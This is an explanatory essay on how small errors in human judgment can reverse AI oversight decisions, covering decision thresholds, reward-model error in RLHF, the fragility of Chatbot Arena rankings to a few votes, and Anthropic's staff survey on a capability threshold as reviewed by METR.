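# When small errors in human judgment change the outcome of AI oversight

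## What makes a decision sensitive to small errors

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), people check, correct or veto what AI systems do. Most of this work relies on human judgment. Raters pick the better of two answers, reviewers estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, and a developer's staff decide whether a new model is too capable to release. All of these people make mistakes, most of them small. A small mistake has no important effect in many oversight tasks, but in others it reverses the result. A *sensitive decision* is one whose outcome would change if the human judgments behind it shifted by no more than the usual size of people's errors.

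Take a single decision. An AI agent asks to run a command on a company's servers, and a human overseer can approve or block it. If the command is harmless, running it gains 1 unit of value. If it is harmful, running it loses 99. Blocking gains and loses nothing. Write $p$ for the probability of harm. On average, approving is worth

$$(1-p)\times 1 - p\times 99 = 1-100p,$$

which is above zero only while $p$ is below 1%. The overseer should approve below that threshold and block above it.

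Suppose the true probability is 1.1% and the overseer judges it to be 0.9%. The overseer approves a command that should have been blocked, so an error of 0.2 percentage points has reversed the decision. The loss is small, because approving is worth 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 and blocking is worth 0. If the true probability is instead 5% and the overseer still estimates 0.9%, the same approval loses 4, which is forty times as much. The overseer cannot tell the two cases apart, because the estimate, its distance from the threshold and the verdict are the same in both. The loss is larger in the second case because the true probability is much further above the threshold.

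With a benefit $b$ from a harmless action and a loss $L$ from a harmful one, approving is worth $(1-p)b - pL$. Setting that to zero gives the general threshold:

$$p^* = \frac{b}{b+L}.$$

Medicine has used the same formula for decades. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the version that the physicians Pauker and Kassirer devised for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Read "block" for "treat" and "harmful" for "diseased", and $B = 99$ and $H = 1$ give 1% again. (A doctor can also order a test first, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived the probabilities between which testing is the best choice,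 an early use of the value of information.)

People can also misjudge the formula's second input, the loss a harmful command would cause. An overseer who puts the probability of harm at 0.9% should approve the command if the loss would be 99, but block it if the loss would be 111, because the threshold then falls just below 0.9%. Misjudging the loss by about an eighth can therefore change the decision. Losses are often harder to estimate than probabilities, and Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the thresholds doctors act on are often far from the calculated ones. They suggest that one reason is that doctors and patients give harms and benefits different weights from those in the model.

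Two measures help distinguish cases like these. The *flip distance* is the smallest change in the human judgments that changes the outcome. For an overseer who says 0.9%, it is 0.1 percentage points. The *amplification factor* is the size of the change in the outcome divided by the size of the error that caused it. When the truth is 1.1%, an error of 0.2 points worsens the outcome by 0.1 units, so the factor is 0.5 units per point. When the truth is 5%, an error of 4.1 points worsens it by 4 units, so the factor is about 0.98.

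For a choice between two options the factor has a ceiling. Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, work through a couple choosing between an outdoor and an indoor wedding venue without knowing the chance of rain. Guessing on the wrong side of the threshold costs them

$$\text{cost} = |p_{\text{true}} - p^*| \times z,$$

where $z$ adds up what the right choice is worth over the wrong one in each kind of weather. For the overseer, $z = b + L = 100$, or 1 unit per percentage point. Since the threshold lies between the estimate and the truth, the cost can never exceed the error times $z$.

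### Why most wrong choices are cheap

Decision analysts call the pattern in the 1.1% case a *flat maximum*. The curve of expected payoff against the cut-off a person uses has a broad, nearly level top, so a cut-off some way from the best one does almost as well. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards wrote in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (1973) that people had already rediscovered this "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times".

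In some experiments on perception, psychologists pay subjects for correct answers in the hope that the money will make them careful. In one calculation, a subject earns a cent for correctly saying which of two objects is brighter and nothing for a wrong answer. The best rule is to name the first object when its chance of being brighter exceeds 1/2, and the second otherwise. If every degree of certainty between 0 and 1 is equally common, that rule earns an average of 0.75 cents a trial. A subject who uses a cut-off of 1/4 or 3/4 instead loses only about 8% of that. Even a subject who picks a new cut-off at random on every trial loses less than 12%.

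Near the threshold, the two options are worth nearly the same, so a slightly wrong cut-off changes only decisions where the choice hardly matters. Aldous and Bruss turn this into a rule of thumb, the error-squared principle. A larger error flips more decisions, and those decisions lose more on average, so the expected loss grows with the square of the error. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the overseer sees many commands, with true probabilities of harm spread evenly from 0 to 10%. If the overseer rates each command 0.2 points too low, only those between 1% and 1.2% are wrongly allowed. They make up 2% of the total and lose 0.1 each on average, or 0.002 per command reviewed. If the overseer rates each command 2 points too low, 20% are wrongly allowed at an average loss of 1, or 0.2 per command reviewed, which is a hundred times the loss from an error ten times as large.

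Von Winterfeldt and Edwards thought this flatness partly explained why the world keeps working despite the mistakes of the people running it. But even when errors in judgment barely change one payoff, they can greatly change another quantity that depends on the same judgments. In their example, subjects listen for a faint tone in noise, and a subject's cut-off for reporting the tone varies from trial to trial by one standard deviation of the noise. The subject misses out on less than a tenth of the attainable earnings. The experimenter, who uses the same answers to measure how well the subject hears, gets 1.4 on the standard scale when the true figure is 2.0. AI developers are often in the experimenter's position. A rater's carelessness may barely affect the rater and still spoil the data for whoever trains a model on it.

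### When the flat maximum gives no protection

A decision is dangerous only if a small error can flip it and the flip causes a large loss. Approving a command that the overseer thinks is 60% likely to be harmful would lose 59 on average, but the estimate would have to fall by 59 percentage points before anyone approved the command. In the 1.1% case, a small error flips the decision, but the loss is small. The flat maximum argument implies that easy flips and large losses seldom occur together.

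Small errors can matter simply because the stakes are large. Multiplying all the payoffs by a million doesn't change the percentage loss, but von Winterfeldt and Edwards admit that a small percentage of a huge stake is still a lot of money.

Rare disasters are a worse problem, because the error-squared principle does not cover them. Aldous and Bruss exclude "unlikely events with large consequences" and assume that the true probability is not close to 0 or 1. The overseer's decision meets neither condition. The loss from blocking is at most 1, when the command is certainly harmless, while the loss from approving can reach 99. People can also easily misjudge the probability of a rare event by a factor of five, an error that still looks small in percentage points. The overseer who said 0.9% when the true probability was 5% made this kind of error.

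A third case arises when a written policy puts its cut-off away from the true point of indifference. A wrong choice loses little near that point but can lose much more elsewhere. Suppose the company tells overseers to block at 1%, but a harmful command would really lose 999. Approving is then worth $1 - 1000p$, so the true threshold is 0.1%. An overseer who estimates the risk at 0.9% when it is really 1.1% makes the same 0.2-point error at the same cut-off as before, but the expected loss is now 10 instead of 0.1. A short flip distance is therefore reassuring only if somebody has checked that approving and blocking are nearly equal in value at the cut-off.

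### Random and systematic error

So far the overseer has been one person with one estimate. The natural remedy for a short flip distance is to ask more people and average their answers, and whether that helps depends on the kind of error they make. *Random error* differs from one judgment to the next, so that high guesses offset low ones. *Systematic error* leans the same way across judgments. If each of $n$ independent judges has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and they all share a lean of size $s$, the mean squared error of their average is

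$$s^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

More judges shrink the right-hand term and leave the left-hand one alone.

Near a cut-off, averaging judgments can make a wrong decision more likely if the judges share a bias. Suppose approval requires an estimated probability of harm below 1%, and the true probability is 1.2%. Every judge underestimates it by 0.3 points on average, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A single judge wrongly approves about 63% of the time, a panel of nine 84% of the time, and a panel of a hundred more than 99.9% of the time. A single judge's random error sometimes raises the estimate above the cut-off, which leads to the right decision, but averaging across a large panel removes most of that error and leaves the shared bias.

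Comparing judgments with outcomes is the best way to check for systematic bias. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Aldous and Bruss describe how forecasters can correct theirs: if only 15% of the events they rated at 20% happened, they can say 15% the next time. This works for people who make many forecasts about common events. But for an event with a chance of about 1%, it takes roughly ten thousand outcomes to distinguish 0.9% from 1.1% with any confidence, and few overseers will ever have that many.

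### Four ways an error grows

In practice, oversight links many judgments together, and a small error can grow through a cut-off, the multiplication of many judgments, optimization against a learned score, or feedback over time.

A cut-off turns a continuous quantity into a discrete decision. An error has no effect until it exceeds the flip distance, at which point the decision changes and the amplification factor jumps from zero to a value that can be very large. Ranking works the same way, since a small change in either score can make two competitors with nearly equal scores swap places.

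Small errors compound when a conclusion depends on many steps. If a conclusion needs fifty independent steps to be correct and each is 99% likely to be correct, the conclusion is 61% likely to be correct. At 98% per step, the figure is 36%. So a reviewer who overestimates every step by one point, which nobody would notice on any single step, could put the conclusion at 61% when it should be 36%.

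Optimizing against a score means searching for whatever scores highest, which favors items whose scores are too high by mistake. In a simple model by Aldous and Bruss, someone tries to pick the best of a great many items but sees each one's value with some random noise, and there are more items at lower levels of quality. When the noise is small, the loss in quality is small, again in proportion to the square of the noise. With more noise, the loss rises linearly, because there are always more mediocre items and a few of them get high scores by luck. When the error is systematic, the search favors whatever the raters overrate.

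With feedback, the result of one round becomes the starting point of the next. If each round multiplies an error by 1.1, the error is 117 times its original size after fifty rounds, but if each round multiplies it by 0.9, only half a percent of it remains. Whether the error grows or shrinks depends on whether the multiplier is above or below 1, and Aldous and Bruss name such critical values as another place where their squared-error rule fails. As an example, they cite a model of COVID-19 in which even complete data up to the first day of a lockdown were not enough to determine whether the lockdown would bring the disease under control.

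### Learning a score from human comparisons

Developers deliberately optimize chatbots against a learned score, using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks the method into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, people compare pairs of its answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one stage of a longer process that also includes training on tasks whose answers a program can check, but it remains the stage that handles qualities a program can't check.

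To turn comparisons into numbers, reward models generally rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each answer $i$ a score $r_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ stands for the logistic function, no longer for a standard deviation. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because only the differences matter. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$ over all pairs to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, where $r_c$ is the score of the answer the person chose and $r_r$ is the score of the one they rejected.

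Rearranging the formula shows that the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of the preference, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. A small error in the share of raters who prefer an answer therefore changes the score difference much more when the comparison is lopsided than when it is close. If 51% of raters prefer an answer when 50% should have, the difference changes by 0.04. The same one-point error between 98% and 99% changes it by 0.70, more than seventeen times as much. The model also relies on the assumptions that people's preferences are stable and that a single number can express them. Lambert doubts both and notes, for example, that raters' preferences can shift as they label more examples, while the training treats every label as independent.

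A developer can use a reward model without retraining anything. *Best-of-N* selection draws $N$ answers to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Raising $N$ is the simplest way to raise the *optimization pressure* (how hard the system is pushed towards high reward).

To compare the pressure from different methods, researchers measure how far the resulting behavior has drifted from the starting model. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a new distribution of answers $\pi$ and the starting model's distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it is

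$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when the new model often gives answers that the old one would almost never have given. For best-of-N, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the divergence is at most $\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$. This bound is 1.84 for 16 answers and 5.91 for a thousand, so best-of-N drifts slowly even when $N$ is large. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning typically drifts much further.

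To hold it back, most RLHF systems subtract a penalty for drift from the reward. The training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives step by step:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta},$$

with $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward sits in an exponent, and so does any error in it. If the reward model scores one answer too high by $\delta$, the trained model's odds of giving that answer over a correctly scored one are too high by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, an error of 0.2 inflates the odds by 22%. With $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies them by more than seven.

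## A model leaderboard that a few votes can reorder

Chatbot Arena, a public website, uses the Bradley–Terry formula to score whole AI models. A visitor types in a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer or calls a tie. The site began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Every major AI lab uses it, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), and its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

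Arena chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, as developers do when they train a reward model. It fits all the scores together, so a win over a strong opponent raises a model's score more than a win over a weak one, and two models' scores can be compared even if no one has voted between them. Arena counts each vote with a winner twice, and each tie as one win and one loss. It then rescales the scores, which doesn't change their order, and sorts the models by score.

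Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that they had to remove only two of the 57,477 votes (0.003%) in a public dataset to change which of 64 models ranked first. GPT-4-1106-preview had ranked just ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, a later version of the same model. The later version had lost to far weaker models in both votes, and removing those votes moved it into first place.

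In one of these votes, a user asked how to write Python classes that other people could install, and chose a short answer that broke off before the end over a full set of instructions. In the other, a computer science student asked for ideas for challenging C++ projects and chose a list of general AI projects, many of which had little to do with C++. GPT-5.1, which Huang and colleagues used as a judge, rated the losing answer as clearly better both times. Tamara Broderick, the paper's senior author, told MIT News that such users may have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better (*Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*, 2026).

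### Finding the votes that matter

Checking every pair of votes would require refitting the ranking about 1.65 billion times. For sets of 57 votes, a tenth of a percent of the data, there are more than $10^{194}$ combinations. Huang and colleagues avoid this search with a method called the *Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation*.

They begin by putting a weight $w_n$ on each vote, equal to 1 if the vote counts and 0 if they remove it. The fitted scores then depend on the weights:

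$$\hat\theta(w) = \arg\max_\theta \sum_n w_n\, \ell_n(\theta),$$

where $\ell_n(\theta)$ is the log-probability of vote $n$ under the Bradley–Terry model. If $i$ is the leader and $j$ its rival, the quantity of interest is the gap $g(w) = \hat\theta_i(w) - \hat\theta_j(w)$. The order changes when the gap falls below zero.

Next, they approximate the gap by a straight line in the weights, a first-order Taylor expansion around the full data:

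$$g(w) \approx g(1) - \sum_{n\ \text{removed}} \psi_n, \qquad \psi_n = \frac{\partial g}{\partial w_n}\bigg|_{w=1}.$$

The number $\psi_n$ is the influence of vote $n$, the rate at which the gap grows as that vote gains weight. For a vote that isn't a tie, it comes from a formula that requires no refitting:

$$\psi_n = (e_i - e_j)^\top H^{-1} x_n\,(y_n - p_n).$$

The vector $x_n$ records which models played, with 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for the rest. The matrix $H$ measures how precisely the votes together determine the scores, and $e_i - e_j$ selects the difference between the scores of models $i$ and $j$. In the last factor, $y_n$ is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and $p_n$ is its probability of winning under the fitted scores.

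That last factor measures how far a vote differs from the predicted result. Suppose a strong model is predicted to beat a weak one 95% of the time. A win then differs from the prediction by 0.05 and a loss by 0.95, so removing one loss moves the strong model's score nineteen times as far as removing one win. This is why both votes in the Arena example were upsets.

Finally, Huang and colleagues sort the votes by influence and remove those that do most to keep the leader ahead. They then refit the scores exactly and check whether the order has changed. To test a larger group, such as the top five, they repeat this for pairs with one model inside the group and one outside, starting with the pairs whose scores are closest and stopping as soon as one pair switches order. For about 50,000 votes, checking both the top place and the top five took less than three minutes on a laptop.

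The approximation only suggests which votes to try, and the exact refit checks the result, so every flip the method reports is real. But a search that finds no flip doesn't prove the ranking is stable. Several votes can have a large effect together even though none looks influential alone, which statisticians call *masking*. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) documents failures of this kind of search and finds benefits in adaptive methods, which update their choice as they remove data.

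The number of votes found is therefore an upper limit on the flip distance. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, ran a similar search on the same 57,477 votes and had to remove five to change the leader. On WebDev Arena, a sister site for web development, they had to remove 179 votes where Huang and colleagues removed 18, although differences in how the two teams treat ties may explain part of the gap. They also found that reversing three votes, which is closer to what happens when somebody misclicks, was enough to change the leader of Chatbot Arena.

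### Other leaderboards and other judges

Huang and colleagues ran the same test on other leaderboards, on versions in which AI models did the judging, and on two sets of sports results.

| Data | Judge | Comparisons | Removals that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Match results | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
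| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | Match results | 278 | 6 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

Lower places on Chatbot Arena were just as easy to change. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five, and removing one vote changed which were in the top ten or the top twenty.

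MT-bench was the most robust of the AI leaderboards. It consists of 80 carefully designed questions, each with a follow-up, on skills such as mathematics, reasoning and writing. The human raters were experts, mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues think the expert raters and better questions probably explain why it was more robust than Chatbot Arena, where visitors supply both the questions and the votes.

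The raters cannot fully explain why MT-bench is more robust, because the version with AI judges was also far more robust than any of the crowdsourced arenas. The number of models also contributes. MT-bench has only six, so the average model takes part in a third of all comparisons, compared with about 3% in an arena of 64. Changing the gap between two models by a given amount therefore tends to take a larger share of the votes on MT-bench.

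The gap between the leader and the next model also affects how easily a ranking changes. Removing 2 votes was enough to change the top-ranked model in Chatbot Arena. After Huang and colleagues deleted every vote involving the runner-up, it took 38 removals, and after they deleted the second- to fifth-placed models, it took 63. The questions and the raters may well make a ranking more stable too, but this comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of having fewer and less evenly matched models.

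Replacing human judges with AI judges did not consistently make the rankings more or less sensitive. On Chatbot Arena, the human ranking was slightly more sensitive for the top one, five, ten and twenty models, and the AI ranking was slightly more sensitive for the top three. On MT-bench, the AI ranking was more sensitive at every cut-off tested.

These figures all describe the worst possible choice of votes. When Huang and colleagues instead removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the leader stayed in first place in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed there in 97% of trials. On all the other data sets, removing 1% at random never changed the leader. So losing a few votes by chance is unlikely to reorder most of these rankings.

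Widespread careless voting or deliberate vote rigging can change the rankings more. Huang and colleagues cite Zhao, Rush and Goyal, who replaced 10% of votes with random ones and found that two models could move by as many as five ranks. They also cite Min, Pang and colleagues, who showed that adding a few hundred rigged votes to 1.7 million real ones could significantly change the top of the ranking.

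### The same test in economics and medicine

The method comes from economics, where Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) used it in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* to test whether a handful of people decided the results of large studies. In a Mexican trial of microcredit (small loans, usually to poor households), the estimated effect on business profits was −4.5. Removing one of the 16,561 households changed it to +0.4. Removing 15 produced a statistically significant gain of 7.0.

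The Mexican estimate was too noisy to be significant, but clearer results can also be fragile. An Oregon study found that access to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, improved every health measure the researchers looked at. For most of those measures, Broderick and colleagues obtained a significant effect in the opposite direction by removing less than 1% of the sample.

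An ordinary significance test doesn't detect this problem because the standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, while the effect of removing the most influential 1% of the data hardly depends on sample size. For example, if 50,000 measurements follow a bell curve with an average 0.02 standard deviations above zero, that average is about 4.5 standard errors from zero, which is very strong evidence of a positive effect. Yet removing the highest 1% lowers the average by about 0.027 standard deviations and makes it negative.

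If Arena collected ten times as many votes and the gap between two models stayed the same, you would have to remove roughly twenty votes instead of two to reverse their order on the leaderboard, but that would still be 0.003% of the total. More votes make the scores more precise but don't change how evenly matched the models are.

Broderick and colleagues suggest keeping results that fail the test but treating them as less likely to hold in a population somewhat different from the one studied. For Arena, that population could be next month's visitors or the customers of a company choosing a model.

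Medical researchers have a simpler version called the *fragility index*, which Walsh and colleagues proposed in 2014. It is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a trial's result to cross the threshold of statistical significance (Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues, 2024, *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?*). *The Fragility of Statistically Significant Results in Randomized Clinical Trials for COVID-19* gives the usual procedure. In the group with fewer events, such as deaths, the researcher changes one non-event at a time to an event and recalculates the p-value with Fisher's exact test until it reaches 0.05 or higher.

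Suppose 1 of 100 treated patients dies, compared with 9 of 100 untreated patients. The p-value is 0.018. If one more treated patient had died, the p-value would be 0.058, so the fragility index is 1.

Trials typically have a low fragility index. The median was 2 in the 123 head and neck cancer trials in *The fragility index*, and 3 in the 66 trials in *The Fragility Index of Randomized Controlled Trials for Preterm Neonates*. It was 5 in the 35 trials of neck disc replacement in *The Fragility of Statistical Findings in Cervical Disc Arthroplasty*, and 7 in the 17 trials in *The Fragility Index in a Cohort of Pediatric Randomized Controlled Trials*. In 58% of the cancer trials, the number of patients who had dropped out of contact was at least as large as the fragility index.

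A low index adds little reason for concern beyond the p-value, because the two measures largely overlap. In the trials on premature infants, their correlation was −0.86. A trial that only just reaches significance will almost always have a low index. Removing votes from a leaderboard has a similar limitation, since it mostly reveals that two models were nearly tied.

### When first place matters

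If two models are nearly tied, it may not matter which one comes first. Suppose a model has been in 2,000 votes against a typical mix of opponents. Removing two losses that each had a 5% chance of happening would raise its score by about 0.005. If that is enough to overtake the leader, the leader was expected to win only about 50.1% of votes between the two. By that measure, a company that picks the wrong one to summarize its sales reports loses almost nothing, which is another example of the flat maximum.

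The company could still lose a lot if one of the models is much worse at summarizing sales reports, because an Arena score averages over everything visitors ask. But the company would not have learned this from a different order at the top. It would have to test both models on its own reports.

People also use the ranking to decide which models deserve attention. When an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model reached second place in 2025, the software developer Simon Willison took this as a sign that the update was worth knowing about. Third place would have been nearly as good a sign.

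AI developers use Arena to evaluate and design models, and they often ask whether a new version is better than the old one. The top two models in the ranking were an older and a newer version of GPT-4. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model are 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry scores predict. Such versions differ in only a few details, so those details decide the vote. To learn which version is better, a developer would do better to count the direct votes between them than to compare their ranks. Correcting the Bradley–Terry formula for this effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so a more accurate formula would not remove the near-ties.

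The flat maximum gives no protection when first place itself carries a large reward, as it does in prediction markets. Accrue's *Will Company F have the best AI model* describes a bet that pays out on the company whose model has the highest Arena score at noon Eastern Time on June 30, 2026. If two models tie, the company whose name comes first in the alphabet wins. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* lists a market with a similar tie-break.

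A bet on which model ranks first pays the same whether the lead is a thousandth of a point or a hundred points. Two careless votes could decide the entire payout, and the amplification factor has no upper limit, because any error that changes the leader, however small, changes the payout by the same amount. The same is true of any contract, bonus or advertising claim that depends on ranking first. Such rewards also give people a reason to cast dishonest votes, which introduce systematic error.

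### What Arena has changed

Huang and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are, using prompts that separate models better, and checking the quality of votes. Arena has made changes in the last two areas, though it doesn't present them as a response to the paper. Since September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has removed the votes of users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. This should catch people who repeatedly vote arbitrarily, but probably not a careful user who misclicks once. In November 2025, Arena added a leaderboard based on the most demanding 5.5% of prompts, which it says separate the models more sharply.

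In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from the 10% of ordinary one-model chats that it had been turning into contests between two models. These extra votes narrow the confidence intervals, but Arena found two biases in them. Voters favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrected for both by adding a term for each to the Bradley–Terry fit.

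Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* explains that the ranking code and a fraction of the votes are public, so anyone can run the removal test on those votes.

Arena has also changed how it presents near-ties. Each model now has a rank based on its score alone and a *rank spread*, the range from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so readers can see when several models might deserve first place.

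This makes the ranking account better for random error, but a small number of votes can still change it. Huang and colleagues tested a ranking that used the same formula as the best possible rank. On Chatbot Arena, removing 29 votes (0.05%) brought another model into the group tied for first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter condition, requiring the challenger's whole interval to lie above the other model's. Across their data sets, meeting this condition took 13 times as many changes on average as reversing the order of the scores. On Chatbot Arena, reversing 12 votes was enough to meet it at the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place.

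## A capability threshold judged by a survey of sixteen staff

Arena collects millions of votes from the public, but far fewer people may take part when a developer judges whether a new model is dangerously capable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets capability thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy and commits to extra safeguards once a model crosses one. In early 2026, its threshold for automating AI research and development (R&D), called *AI R&D-4*, was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level ...". Anthropic worries that such a model could speed up AI progress until the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk no longer worked.

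Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released with the model in February, concluded that the model had not crossed this threshold. For earlier models, Anthropic had relied on automated tests, reasoning that a model that failed at short research tasks could not do a researcher's job. Opus 4.6 passed most of these tests. In one, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster; Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. On a set of small research tasks, it scored 0.612. Anthropic would have been confident that the model fell short of the threshold if it had scored below 0.6.

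Passing these tests doesn't prove that a model can replace a researcher, because the job also involves weeks of loosely defined work. But the tests could no longer rule out that possibility, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

### The question and the answers

Anthropic asked sixteen staff whether Opus 4.6, with better tools and scaffolding (the software that organizes a model's work), could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. A "yes" meant the respondent put the probability above 50%. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

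Several of the five who said yes had given other answers that conflicted with it. Some, for example, doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either judged the model against an easier or different threshold, or become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives the final count as zero out of 16.

That count was slightly wrong. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". So fifteen people ended up below 50%, and one gave no usable answer.

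Anthropic had good reason to clarify a question that had been misunderstood, since the answers were inconsistent. But it contacted only the five people who had said yes, so the follow-up could only lower the number of yes answers. If each of the eleven who said no had a 10% chance of having judged against too hard a threshold, there was a 69% chance that at least one of them would have switched to yes after a similar conversation. METR considers the selective follow-up a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

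### What crossing the threshold would have triggered

Under the policy, crossing AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to meet a security standard that it already applied to Opus 4.6. Anthropic would also have needed a written case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level.

Anthropic wrote such a report anyway. With the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write one for every later, more capable frontier model, so that complying with the policy would not depend on borderline judgments. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on February 10, a few days after releasing the model. A small change in the survey answers may have been enough to flip the conclusion, but because of this promise, a wrong conclusion would have changed little about what Anthropic had to do.

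Anthropic also had other evidence for its conclusion. Staff reported that the model lacked "taste", struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of context in large codebases. A separate look at internal use found many real tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Anthropic also acknowledged uncertainty. It described the model as being in a "gray zone" and thought it highly likely that models in the near future could cross the threshold.

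The survey mattered more in Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026. There it was the main support for the much broader claim that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

### METR's verdict

METR agreed that this risk was very low but found the evidence in the *Risk Report* inadequate to establish it. Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research.

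METR's most serious criticisms of the survey concerned the answer options and the respondents' ability to judge. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so respondents who saw almost no chance would have ticked the same box as those who saw a 45% chance. METR's randomized trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had also made it doubt that people can judge such effects accurately. It especially doubted that people could estimate how much a model they had barely used would improve with better tools.

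It had two further objections to the argument built on the survey. The first was that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. The second was that Anthropic had not shown that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, as it would have to be to serve as the early warning.

METR called the small number of respondents a minor issue. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either including an option such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents choose any percentage.

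METR was not fully independent in this work, because it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic published no such objection and made no redactions.

### The majority rule for Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic had run a similar survey three months earlier. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that 18 staff members, most of them among the 30 heaviest users of the company's coding tool, spent over two hours testing the model on their own work. Anthropic then asked them directly whether the model could completely automate a junior researcher.

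This time Anthropic had a rule that it would treat the model as below the threshold if fewer than half of the respondents said yes and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. None of the 18 thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. The median estimate was a twofold boost, so the model met both conditions easily.

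Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to the rule but not to the verdict. Under the rule, up to eight of the 18 staff could have said yes and the model would still have been judged below the threshold. Greenblatt argued that if even a quarter of them thought the model could automate a junior researcher's job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could. Greenblatt thought Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but largely because it was similar to earlier models and because of outside test results. Greenblatt would have been much less sure based on the system card alone.

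The objection is that the rule relies on a count of people when it should rely on an estimated probability. Suppose four of 16 respondents see a 60% chance that a model has crossed the threshold and twelve see a 20% chance. Only a quarter say yes, but the average estimate is 30%. If wrongly clearing a dangerous model does ten times as much harm as taking an unnecessary precaution, the formula $p^* = b/(b+L)$ gives a cut-off of 1/11, or about 9%. The average estimate is more than three times the cut-off, but the model still passes under the majority rule.

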